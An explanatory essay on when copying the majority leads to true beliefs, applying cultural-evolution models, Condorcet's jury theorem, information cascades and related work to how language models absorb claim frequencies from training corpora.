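# When Copying the Majority Tracks Truth in Language Model Training Data

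## What is majority copying, and why does it matter for training data?

Majority copying means taking up a belief or habit because many other people already have it. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how ideas and skills change as people learn them from one another, have built mathematical models of it since the 1980s, largely to find out when it leads learners to good answers and when it keeps bad ones in circulation. The same question applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from a huge collection of text, called a training corpus, and tend to repeat the claims that are common in it. Whether those claims are also true depends on how they became common.

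Pesantez Aviles, Torres-Toukoumidis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 269 university teachers in Ecuador for *Educational neuromyths in higher education*. They found that 91.8% agreed that the brain can learn and adapt throughout life, and 90.7% agreed that students learn better when teaching matches their personal style, whether visual, auditory or kinaesthetic. Only the first claim has good evidence behind it. If style matching worked, "visual" students would gain most from one kind of lesson and "auditory" students from another, but reviewers have found little sign of this. The teachers were not a representative sample, and the questionnaire put every statement in the affirmative, which inflates agreement with true and false statements alike. But belief in learning styles is also common outside Ecuador. An earlier survey, *Dispelling the Myth*, found 93% agreement among the general public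 and 78% even among people with a lot of exposure to neuroscience.

A learner who had only these people's writings could not tell the two claims apart by counting. It would need some other cue, such as who makes a claim, whether those people reached it independently, how well it fits with the rest of the text, or what else the same page gets wrong. There is a little evidence for the last cue. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) used news articles in which annotators had labelled every event as true or false, and found that two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so the result is only indirect evidence about false claims.

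The same contrast appears in real training data. For *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte open corpus, for documents on medical claims and had a language model sort up to 100 documents per claim by the side they took. Among the documents that took a side, 61% supported the claim that fluoridated water raises the risk of cancer, which the researchers list as disputed or debunked, and 83% supported the claim that the MMR vaccine is safe and prevents measles. These percentages are rough estimates of corpus frequency, the share of the relevant passages in a training corpus that state a given answer. A claim can appear in many documents and still have a low share. Dolma holds roughly 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism and only 5,000 that link fluoride to cancer, but the autism claim has a share of just 31% because many other documents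 reject it.

### How a model learns from text

Training starts with a long stage called pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given the tokens so far. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually follows, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a statistical model of long sequences of words that people wrote.

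The penalty for each prediction in this procedure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that 100 passages are identical up to a certain point, after which 60 state answer A and 40 state answer B. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%, whichever answer is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes this goal as fitting the distribution of the training text. Real passages are almost never identical up to the disputed word, so a model's accuracy can be higher or lower than the share of correct answers in its data. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that models tend to prefer the correct answer even when documents contradict each other.

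Most of the people who wrote the corpus also learned its claims from others. Few people who write about fluoride, for example, have measured anything themselves. When asked where they got their information about the brain, 61% of the Ecuadorian teachers named courses or professional development, 43% scientific books or journals, 26% AI tools and 22% social media. A claim has usually been copied several times before it appears in a corpus, and training copies it again. A claim can therefore be frequent in a corpus because many people investigated it or because many people repeated one person's guess.

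### The copying rules

Students of cultural evolution call each competing answer or habit a variant, and they classify learners by the rule they use to choose a variant. Several of these rules have "bias" in their names. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (Kunst and Mesoudi, 2024) explains that "bias" here is a statistical term for a departure from copying people at random and doesn't imply criticism. Some of the everyday examples below come from *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024), and the yam grower example comes from *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*.

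| Rule | What the learner does | Example from human life | Counterpart in model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased copying | Adopts a variant with a probability equal to its frequency | A newcomer copies the table manners of one person picked at random | The model gives an answer a probability equal to its corpus frequency |
| Conformist copying | Adopts the most common variant with a probability greater than its frequency | A newcomer asks three colleagues and goes with the majority | The model gives the most common answer more than its corpus frequency |
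| Prestige bias | Prefers to copy those whom others respect, cite or attend to | A student picks the economics textbook by a Nobel laureate | Developers include extra text from sources that many others cite |
| Success bias | Prefers to copy those whose results are visibly better | A gardener copies the neighbour who grows the best yams | Developers keep the datasets that raise a model's test scores |
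| Content bias | Favours a variant for what it is, whoever has it and however common it is | A tennis player prefers larger rackets, whoever owns them | A claim that fits the rest of the corpus is easier to learn than an equally common one that does not |
| Individual learning | Finds something out from the world, without copying | A cook tastes the soup | None in pretraining; in later training, a model can run its code and see whether it works |

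Developers make most of the choices involved in prestige and success bias. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model, describes how its developers trained the model after pretraining on another 100 billion tokens that they considered high-quality. They chose among candidate datasets partly by running quick trials to see which ones improved particular abilities. This is close to success bias, but it is only as good as its measure of success. A dataset that improves a model's mathematics may still make false claims about fluoride.

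A learner can judge a person's prestige from their job title or clothes, or from how much attention that person gets from others. Nakata and colleagues point out that when learners go by attention, prestige bias becomes a kind of conformity in choosing whom to copy. Similarly, a filter that favours web pages with many incoming links would look like a check on quality but would partly count popularity a second time.

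### The conformist copying function

Let *p* be the frequency of a variant when there are two of them, and *q* the probability that a learner adopts it. The usual formula is

q = p^s / (p^s + (1 − p)^s)

where *s* sets the strength of conformity. Take a variant that 60% of people hold. With *s* = 1, *q* is 0.60, which is unbiased copying. With *s* = 2 it is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. As *s* grows very large, *q* approaches 1 and the learner always sides with the majority.

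The small gap between 0.60 and 0.69 compounds when each generation learns from the one before. Unbiased copying leaves a 60% variant at 60%, apart from chance fluctuations. Kunst and Mesoudi show that even very weak conformity, with *s* = 1.1, eventually carries the more common variant to 100%. Each round raises the variant's odds to the power *s*, so with *s* = 1.1 a variant that starts at 60% reaches 61% after one round, 74% after ten and 94% after twenty.

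Conformist copying doesn't require anyone to know the true frequencies. In *Model 5*, an online tutorial on such models, it arises when learners ask three people at random and go with the majority. If 60% of the population holds A, all three people hold it with a probability of 0.216 and exactly two with a probability of 0.432, so the learner adopts A 64.8% of the time.

With more than two variants, the denominator becomes the sum of all the frequencies, each raised to the power *s*. The leading variant then gains even if most people hold other variants. At frequencies of 40%, 30% and 30%, an *s* of 2 raises the leading variant to 47%. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, compare a rule of this kind with the way a model picks its words. A low temperature, a setting that makes likely outputs even more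 likely, has a similar sharpening effect, but it acts on the model's learned probabilities and not directly on frequencies.

The formula contains no term for truth. If a learner with *s* = 2 met the two medical claims at their frequencies in Dolma, conformity would raise its probability of accepting the fluoride claim from 61% to 71% and the MMR vaccine claim from 83% to 96%, making it more likely to be wrong on one question and right on the other.

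Someone who adopts a variant 60% of the time when 60% of people use it is therefore not conformist in the sense used in cultural evolution. Social psychologists, and many other people, use the word more loosely for any tendency to follow a behaviour more as it becomes more common. *Conformity in mate choice* (Nöbel, Jacquet and colleagues, 2022) traces the popular usage to Solomon Asch, whose experiments in the 1950s showed that people would give up their own judgement on a simple visual task when a majority disagreed with them. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of cultural evolution as a field, introduced the stricter definition in 1985. Under that definition, a language model that reproduces the proportions of its corpus is an unbiased copier, and it is conformist only if it exaggerates them.

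### True, useful or merely repeated

A corpus shows that a claim is common but usually not why. The claim may be common because it is true and people keep noticing that. Nöbel and colleagues give the example of durian, a popular fruit in South-east Asia with a dreadful smell. A tourist who sees everyone eating it can sensibly infer that it tastes better than it smells.

A claim or usage may also be common because repeating it is useful. Spelling a word the way other people do makes it easier for them to read, and people can avoid their group's disapproval by voicing its opinions. Majority usage is what makes a spelling correct, but an opinion that people voice to avoid disapproval may be false, and its frequency then reflects the pressure to voice it.

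Or people may have passed the claim on. Nobody is sure where the idea that we use only 10% of our brains came from. *Brain Knowledge and the Prevalence of Neuromyths among Prospective Teachers in Greece* cites two commonly suspected sources, a remark by the psychologist William James about our unused mental resources and a misquotation of Albert Einstein, and attributes the idea's spread to repetition in the popular media. Of the Ecuadorian teachers, 73% agreed that humans use only a small part of the brain.

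Next-token training rewards a model equally for predicting each of these. That suits questions about usage, or about what most people believe about learning styles. But to judge whether teaching to a learning style works, corpus frequency is evidence only if something connected what people wrote to what happens in classrooms.

### Where the comparison with a human learner is weak

A person learns from a few hundred acquaintances and some books, whereas pretraining uses a large part of the public web. Chance therefore hardly affects a model's exposure to a widespread claim, though it matters a great deal to someone who asks three colleagues. It still matters to a model's exposure to claims that appear in only a few documents, and some of these claims are common knowledge among people who do not publish. Jia and colleagues found the abbreviation AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable") 10,766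 times in one collection of hospital discharge notes, and estimated that only 12 documents in all of Dolma used it in that sense.

A model also does not choose its sources. A student who distrusts one teacher can go to another, but developers decide what text a model is trained on during pretraining and in what proportions. The model can at most pick up signs in the text itself that one kind of source differs from another.

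The largest difference is that pretraining offers no way to test a claim against the world. *Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023) distinguishes faithfully transmitting what others think from truth-seeking, in which a learner acts on the world and revises its beliefs. Four-year-olds who want to know which blocks switch on a toy machine put blocks on it and watch. Children who imitate adults also tend to leave out actions that look like mistakes, whereas pretraining penalizes a model for failing to predict the mistakes in its text. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) adds that a model in training lacks the social setting from which a child can work out what a speaker intends, although bylines, web addresses and tone preserve some of it. Later stages of training let a model test its answers on tasks with checkable results, such as programming.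 They help much less with questions like the one about learning styles, which require a classroom experiment to test.

Finally, each person in the formula adopts either A or B, while a model has some probability of stating either one, and the wording of a question can change those probabilities. When Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models whether there was any evidence for a disputed medical claim, 10% of the answers supported it. When the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?", 31% of the answers supported it.

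## When is a majority likely to be right?

Whether conformist copying helps a learner depends on how strongly the truth influences what people say. Condorcet's 1785 theorem about juries is the oldest mathematical treatment of the problem. His jurors can stand for any sources of answers, including voters, experts and web pages.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet assumed that there are two possible answers, one of them correct, and that every source gives the correct answer with the same probability *r*, which is above one half. He also assumed independence, meaning that one source's error does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the number of sources grows, provided the number is odd, to avoid ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the sources to repeated tosses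 of a coin weighted towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct ones tends to get closer to *r* and is less likely to fall below one half.

How quickly the majority becomes more reliable as sources are added depends on *r*, the probability that each source is right. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that if each source is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 sources is right 75% of the time, the majority of 51 about 93% and the majority of 101 about 98%. If each source is right only 51% of the time, the majority of 101 is right 58% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 is right 74% of the time.

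If *r* is below one half, the theorem works in reverse, and adding sources makes the majority less likely to be right. With 101 sources that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Even when sources differ in reliability, the majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right if their average reliability stays above one half. But adding sources doesn't always make the majority more accurate, because the new sources may be less reliable than the existing ones. For example, adding a thousand careless web pages to ten careful ones can make the majority less accurate.

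### How much is a margin worth?

A learner usually has the count already and wants to know how far to trust it. Suppose that 60 sources say A and 40 say B, that the sources are independent with a known reliability *r*, and that the learner had no earlier reason to favour either answer. If A is true, 60 sources got it right and 40 got it wrong, and the probability of this pattern is r^60 × (1 − r)^40. If B is true, it is (1 − r)^60 × r^40. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of A, and most of the terms cancel. For a margin of *d* votes,

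odds = (r / (1 − r))^d

With *r* = 0.6 and a margin of 20, the odds in favor of A are 1.5^20, or more than 3,000 to 1. An unbiased copier would adopt A only 60% of the time, and a conformist copier with *s* = 2 only 69% of the time. A rational learner should therefore adopt A much more often than its frequency alone would suggest. The conformist formula gives the same odds only when *s* = 20. Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals*, likewise call copying the majority highly effective if individuals do better than chance and decide independently.

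The odds that the majority is right depend on its margin, not its share. Among ten sources, a 6–4 split gives odds of only 2.25 to 1, or 69%, which happens to match a conformity strength of *s* = 2. No single strength of conformity suits every sample, so a learner who has asked ten people should be mildly conformist, while one who has asked a hundred independent people should side with the majority almost every time.

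All this assumes that *r* is known, but the count cannot reveal it. Goodin and Estlund point out in *The Persuasiveness of Democratic Majorities* (2004) that if 60% of a large electorate support a proposition, then by Condorcet's logic the average voter is right either 60% or 40% of the time. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 90% chance that the sources are 60% reliable on this kind of question and a 10% chance that they are only 40% reliable. If 100 sources then split 60–40 in favor of A, the learner should be just under 90% confident in A. The same split among a million sources would hardly change that, because the remaining doubt is about whether the sources tend to get such questions right.

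A learner could therefore treat the Dolma shares for fluoride and the MMR vaccine as evidence only if it knew that people who write about these subjects are right more often than not.

### Copies and common causes

Now suppose that 100 documents are copies of five originals, 20 of each, and that each original has a 60% chance of being right. The majority of the documents is right only if at least three originals are, and the probability of that is 68%. A 60–40 split among the documents means that three originals disagree with two. With a margin of only one, the odds that the majority is right are 1.5 to 1, down from more than 3,000 to 1. Web pages are copied on a large scale, so this is a practical problem for training corpora.

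Sources can also err together without copying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that even secret votes are usually correlated, because voters share evidence, concepts and working conditions. For instance, several doctors may each run their own test on a patient, but some feature of the patient's body may make every test unreliable.

We can restore independence by considering only cases in which the shared circumstances are the same. Among patients whose bodies distort the tests, for example, doctors' mistakes may be independent of one another. But each doctor may be wrong about these patients more often than right, and a majority is then less reliable than a single doctor. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem that allows for this. It assumes that sources don't always do better than chance, but that they beat it by any given amount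 more often than they fall short by the same amount. The majority is still more reliable in a larger group, but its accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer.

A simple formula estimates how much evidence correlated sources carry. Score each source 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *v* be the variance of each score, a measure of how much it fluctuates. For *n* independent sources, the share that is right has a variance of v/n. If the scores of two sources have an average correlation of *c*, the variance of their total is nv + n(n − 1)cv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share, which is v(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources whose share would fluctuate by the same amount:

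effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

In the example of the five originals, each document has a correlation of 1 with the 19 other copies of its original and 0 with the other 80 documents. The average correlation is 19/99, so the formula gives exactly five. Survey statisticians make a similar correction when they interview several people from the same household, whose answers tend to be similar.

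As *n* grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/*c*. At an average correlation of 0.1, 100 documents carry about as much evidence as nine independent ones, and no number of documents can carry more than ten would. Even at a correlation of 0.01, a million documents carry only about as much as 100 independent ones. This ceiling applies when *c* stays the same as documents are added. A sixth original, reached independently, would lower the average correlation and add more evidence than any number of copies of the first five.

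The formula matches only how much the share of correct answers fluctuates, so putting the effective number into Condorcet's theorem gives an approximation, and two groups with the same average correlation can differ in how often their majorities are wrong. Estimating *c* requires a record of how the same sources did on many questions with known answers; a single vote count is not enough. Such records are easier to collect for language models than for web authors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, treats weakly correlated errors as the reason pooling the forecasts of several models can help.

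### More than two possible answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct one can get the most votes with well under half of the total. List and Goodin extended Condorcet's theorem to plurality voting, in which the most common answer wins. They still assumed that sources are independent, but instead of requiring *r* to exceed one half, they required only that each source be more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

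Suppose each source has a 30% chance of giving the correct answer, a 20% chance of giving each of three wrong answers, and a 10% chance of giving a fourth wrong answer. Although 70% of the answers are wrong, the correct one is the single most common answer 81% of the time with 101 sources and 98% of the time with 301.

If the correct answer stays at 30% but one wrong answer now has a 40% chance and two others have 20% and 10%, the most likely wrong answer usually wins. List and Goodin's figures for a split of this kind show it leading 87% of the time among 101 sources and 98% among 301. Each source is as reliable as before, but the sources now produce a coherent error, a false answer that comes from one consistent rule or story, so that those who err agree with each other.

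People multiplying two long numbers make many different mistakes, so the most common answer is probably correct even if most people get it wrong. But people who don't know the capital of Australia tend to make the same mistake and say Sydney. They may not have copied it from anyone, since each can separately infer that the best-known city is the capital. Removing duplicates would not correct such an error.

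### How rational people can all settle on the wrong answer

People often look at what others have chosen before choosing for themselves. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can lead a whole population to the wrong answer even if everyone reasons well.

In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out thinking that A is very slightly more likely to be better. Each person also has a private hint, and all hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person works out what the first one's hint must have been. It cancels her own, so she falls back on the slight initial advantage and goes to A too. She would have done so whatever her hint was, so the third person learns nothing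 from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. All 100 people eat at A, even though their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Economists call this an information cascade. In a simple version, people have no initial preference, every hint is right 60% of the time, and anyone who finds the evidence tied follows their own hint. Each choice reveals that person's hint until one answer is two ahead. After that, a single contrary hint cannot outweigh the earlier choices, so everybody picks the leading answer, which is wrong 31% of the time. (In Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's version, people settle ties by tossing a coin, and the figure is 37%.) Even if thousands more people join, the odds that the leading answer is right stay at 2.25 to 1, the same as when it was two ahead. A majority vote by 101 people who each followed their own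 hint would be right 98% of the time.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), describes outcomes ranging from efficient pooling of information to a complete halt in learning. It also describes mass behaviour as fragile. In the simple version, a cascade rests on so little evidence that one well-publicised test can reverse it. A cascade also depends on people seeing what others chose but not why. If the first diners had told the rest about their hints, the cascade to A would not have lasted. Similarly, an author who reads ten articles that assert a claim and writes an eleventh may add nothing, but one who can read the evidence behind the ten can weigh it afresh.

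### Do followers add any evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether people who take their belief from someone else give the rest of us any further reason to share it. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that they often don't. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and asked whether their number should impress an outsider. Let X and Y be two people who both believe a claim H. Learning this multiplies the odds of H by

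[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

The second fraction is Y's contribution. A blind follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the fraction equals 1 and Y adds nothing. The same holds for someone who agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as the figure is 80% in both cases. Goldman required that Y be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. He thought creationists depended more heavily on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists did, so he held that outnumbering those scientists would not make creationists more credible.

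Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), rejected the principle behind this argument. Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* gives his example of people who repeat a meteorologist's forecast. They may be bad at forecasting but good at judging meteorologists, and if they trust her because they know her record, their agreement is a reason for others to trust her too. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person who considers whether a source is reliable and looks out for contrary evidence can add support even if the belief itself came from that source. She thought that people who merely parrot a source add nothing because they are not reasoning well, and that no special rule about dependence was needed to explain this.

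In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Zach Barnett replied with a case in which nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people can tell a chicken's sex by its strut, and one person, Dawn, can tell it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the millions judge a chicken to be male and Dawn judges it to be female, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely, because anyone who knew one strut-watcher's conclusion could have predicted all the others. For Barnett, an opinion that can be predicted with certainty from another in this way depends completely on it and adds no evidence.

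This accounts for much of what Coady and Lackey argued. If we didn't know whether someone would find the meteorologist trustworthy, hearing him repeat her forecast tells us that he did, which is evidence of her reliability. If we already knew that he trusted her, hearing him repeat today's forecast adds nothing. A thousand followers who each checked her record separately are therefore better evidence than a thousand who trust her because the others do, since the second group may be only a cascade.

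Agreement from a follower who checks for mistakes can be stronger evidence than agreement from an independent source. In one of Barnett's cases, a student named Chad copies Beth's answers but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. Suppose there are two possible answers, Beth is right 60% of the time, and Chad never changes a correct answer. They agree on the right answer with a probability of 0.6 and on the wrong one with a probability of 0.2, so when they agree, the odds that they are right are 3 to 1. If two students worked independently and were each 60% reliable, the odds would be only 2.25 to 1. By the same reasoning, a copied claim that a competent fact-checker has checked and kept may deserve more weight than a second author's unaided opinion.

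### Answers that are more popular than people expect

People who are right sometimes know that they are in the minority, and this knowledge can reveal the correct answer. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Their method chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group predicted on average.

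One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people think so, but the capital is Harrisburg. To see why the method works, suppose everyone knows that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 65% would say yes if it were not. Nobody is certain whether it is, so everyone predicts that between 65% and 90% will say yes. If people first consider the two possibilities equally likely and then adjust for their own hunch, the average prediction is 76%. Because Philadelphia is not the capital, 65% say yes. That is a majority, but a smaller one than people predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

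The method depends on people having a fairly accurate idea of what others believe. If 10% of a population accept a conspiracy theory and the average guess is that 5% do, the method selects the conspiracy theory. It also needs people's predictions of others' answers, which appear only occasionally in a training corpus. Someone who writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has no reason to mention Canberra, but someone who correctly names Canberra may add that many people think it is Sydney. A learner that noticed which answers are mentioned as other people's mistakes would have a cue that it couldn't get from counting answers.

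## When does evolution favour copying the majority?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that sources are right more often than not. Models of cultural evolution also have to explain how the sources became reliable. In these models, some people learn from the world and do better than chance, and people with harmful habits are less likely to survive and pass them on. Both processes make good variants more common, so anyone who copies benefits without having to learn from the world themselves.

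Suppose that in each generation 20% of people judge for themselves which of two behaviours is better, and are right 70% of the time. The other 80% copy the previous generation. If they copy people at random, the share with the better behaviour settles at 70%, no higher than the accuracy of those who judge for themselves. If each copier instead asks three people and follows the majority, the share settles at about 93%. The people who judge for themselves keep giving the better behaviour a slight lead, and copying the majority enlarges it.

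### Rogers' paradox

Individual learning can be dangerous. Rats find out what is edible by eating it, and some of them poison themselves. A rat that copied its elders would run less risk, but *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) showed that copying need not make a species more successful on average.

Alan Rogers imagined a species called the snerdwump. A snerdwump gains an amount *b* if its behaviour suits the environment and loses *b* if it doesn't. Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort reduces their gain by a fraction *c*, to b(1 − c). Social learners copy a random member of the previous generation, which takes no effort. In each generation there is a probability *u* that the environment is reset at random, which makes any older information about it worthless.

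Let *p* be the share of social learners. A copied behaviour comes from someone who learned it directly one generation ago with a probability of 1 − p, two generations ago with a probability of p(1 − p), and so on. The chance that the information is still good is 1 − u after one generation and (1 − u)² after two. Adding up all the possibilities gives a copier's average gain:

b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

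With *c* = 0.4 and *u* = 0.1, individual learners gain 0.6b. A lone copier among them gains 0.9b, so copying spreads. Once half the population copies, copiers gain 0.82b. If 90% copied, copiers would gain only 0.47b, because most of them would be copying other copiers and getting old information. Copying stops spreading when 83% of the population copies. Copiers and individual learners then both gain 0.6b, the same as every snerdwump gained before copying appeared.

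The population is also right less often than before. When everyone learned individually, everyone had the right behaviour. Now copiers have it 80% of the time, and the population as a whole has it 83% of the time. Average success hasn't fallen, but only because copiers avoid the effort of learning individually.

Rogers still thought most people would agree that human culture is adaptive, and he listed features missing from his model that might explain why. His snerdwumps did not favour successful individuals or useful behaviours when copying, improve on what they copied, or choose how to learn based on the quality of the available information. Researchers have since added other features, including an AI system that everyone can copy. Some additions make matters worse. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) found that when a population is spread out in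 space, copying can take hold even while it lowers average success.

### Copying first and checking afterwards

Snerdwumps either always copy or never do. The textbook chapter *Rogers paradox a solution* calls this obviously unrealistic, since most animals that can learn for themselves can also learn from others. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added a learner that copies first and learns individually only if the result is unsatisfactory.

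Suppose that everyone in the example above learns this way and that noticing a failure costs nothing. A random reset leaves the environment as it was half the time, so a copied behaviour fails in only 5% of cases. Learners pay the cost of 0.4b only in those cases, so the average gain is 0.98b instead of 0.6b. Enquist and colleagues found that critical learners always do better than pure copiers and usually better than pure individual learners. Once common, critical learners resist replacement by the other two types unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying costs much more than individual learning.

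The strategy only works if failures are visible. Someone who touches the radiator cap of an overheated engine finds out at once that this was a mistake, but a person who spends too long in the sun may get skin cancer 20 or 30 years later and could hardly work out the connection from personal experience. Teachers who match their lessons to learning styles are closer to the second case. Their pupils learn something either way, so nothing prompts the teachers to check whether the matching helps.

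### Henrich and Boyd's simulations

Rogers' copiers picked someone at random to copy. Boyd and Richerson had shown in 1985 that natural selection could instead favour conformists, who copy the majority, when different places call for different behaviours. John Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, doubted that this would hold if the environment also changed over time. Just after a change, the behaviour that used to work is common and the one that works now is rare, so conformists should keep copying the old one.

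To find out, Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, simulated several groups of people, each living in one of two environments. There were two behaviours, one suited to each environment. Every generation went through the same steps:

1. People copied a behaviour from the previous generation, with a degree of conformity that they had inherited.
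2. They looked for evidence about which behaviour was better, and kept the copied one if the evidence was too weak. How much evidence they required was also inherited.
3. Some of them moved to another group.
4. Those with the wrong behaviour were less likely to survive.

A group's environment could also switch from one generation to the next. At the start, 99.99% of people relied entirely on individual learning, and the rest covered every combination of 20 levels of copying and 20 levels of conformity. The researchers ran 152 simulations of 300,000 generations each, varying one condition at a time.

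| Condition | Strength of conformity (0 to 1) | Share of learning done by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Environment stays the same with probability 0.98 | Just below 1 | 67% |
| Environment stays the same with probability 0.70 | Above 0.8 | 20% |
| Environment stays the same with probability well below 0.60 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Individual learning is right 79% of the time | Above 0.9 | About 85% |
| Individual learning is right 94% of the time | Above 0.9 | 15% |

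Conformity stayed close to its maximum when the environment had a 0.80 to 0.98 probability of remaining the same each generation, and collapsed when that probability was below about 0.60. It also stayed above 0.9 when individual learning was right 62% to 94% of the time. Below that range, the most common behaviour was little better as a guide than a randomly chosen person's. Heavy reliance on copying evolved much less readily, since it needed both a stable environment and difficult individual learning. Provided there was at least a little migration, Henrich and Boyd found no case in which people came to rely heavily on copying without also becoming conformist.

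The "maximum" conformity in the simulations is fairly mild. It amounts to asking three people and going with the majority, so a learner has a 65% chance of adopting a behaviour that 60% of people share. We can't tell from the simulations whether natural selection would have favoured stronger conformity.

Tooby was right that conformity slows a population down. In the example with 20% observers, suppose the worse behaviour suddenly becomes the better one. If the other 80% copy at random, most people have switched after four generations. If they ask three people and follow the majority, it takes 19. Evolution could still favour conformity in Henrich and Boyd's populations because they copied less when the environment changed often. When 80% of learning is individual, a new majority forms quickly, and those who still copy can safely follow it.

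### Changes of place and changes over time

Copying the majority helps a learner avoid the unsuitable habits that migrants bring, because most residents already do what works locally. It doesn't help when the environment changes for everyone, because the majority's behaviour is then out of date.

Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012), in *Adaptive Social Learning Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, modelled the two situations separately. In the spatial model, there were many places, and each had its own best behaviour. If following the majority cost no more than copying at random, conformists took over the whole population whenever

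cost of individual learning > migration rate × penalty for the wrong behaviour

For example, if a fifth of people move in each generation and the wrong behaviour halves the chance of survival, conformists win as long as individual learning lowers survival by more than 10%. In the temporal model, conformists persisted only alongside individual learners, and only in a fairly narrow range of conditions.

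The number of variants matters too. With two, conformity helps the better one only if more than half of people already have it. With *n* variants, the threshold can fall as low as 1/n. Suppose that 40% of people have the best behaviour and a learner copies the majority of three people, choosing at random if all three differ. If the other 60% share one inferior behaviour, the learner picks the best one 35% of the time. If they are split evenly among three inferior behaviours, the learner picks it 45% of the time. Most of the improvement from adding variants comes from going from two to four.

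This is the same as the difference between scattered and coherent errors in a vote. Nakahashi and colleagues point out that copying mistakes have an effect similar to migration, because people who misremember or misunderstand something keep adding new wrong variants. Conformity filters these variants out well if each person makes a different mistake.

### Copying success instead

Later models often gave conformity a smaller role. *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists* (Kandler and Laland, 2013) reviews these models and describes an objection by Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues, who thought it unrealistic to assume that people know every existing variant, or that there are only two. In their model, dropping either assumption made conformity less successful.

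That seems to contradict the finding that extra variants help conformists. The effect probably depends on how common the best variant is initially. If it is already the most common, extra variants split the rest of the population among more alternatives. If someone has just invented it, hardly anyone has it, so conformists will pass it over however many other variants there are.

Success bias doesn't have this problem, because a learner who can see that a new method works better can adopt it while it is still rare. When Nakahashi and colleagues added success-biased learners to their temporal model, conformists mattered even less than before. In the spatial model, though, success bias never evolved if judging success reduced fitness more than finding out what most people did. If the two reduced fitness equally, neither strategy had an advantage, since both led to the behaviour that worked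 locally.

Success bias depends on being able to tell who is successful and why. The shape of a good hunter's arrows, for example, may have little to do with his success. When success is hard to judge or explain, following the majority can be the better choice. The two rules can also be combined. Nakahashi and colleagues describe a learner who first picks out the most successful people in a sample and then does what most of them do. If there are no visible differences in success, this rule becomes ordinary conformity.

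### How much conformity can a population afford?

In the example with 20% observers, conformity delayed the switch to a new behaviour but didn't prevent it. Now suppose that only 10% of people observe for themselves, still with 70% accuracy, and everyone else asks three people. While the better behaviour stays the same, 97% of people have it, slightly more than before. But if the other behaviour becomes better, it spreads to only about 9% of people, because copiers abandon it faster than observers can reintroduce it.

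Kandler and Laland found a similar trade-off in a more elaborate model. They placed 15 variants on a map where conditions differed from place to place, and changed part of the map at every step. They then looked for the mixture of learning strategies that gave the population the best average fit to its surroundings. In less stable environments, the best mixture had more individual learning and stronger conformity. Strong conformity therefore worked best with fewer conformists, because new behaviours could survive it only if enough individual learners introduced them. Even so, at least 55% of the population learned socially in each of the best mixtures.

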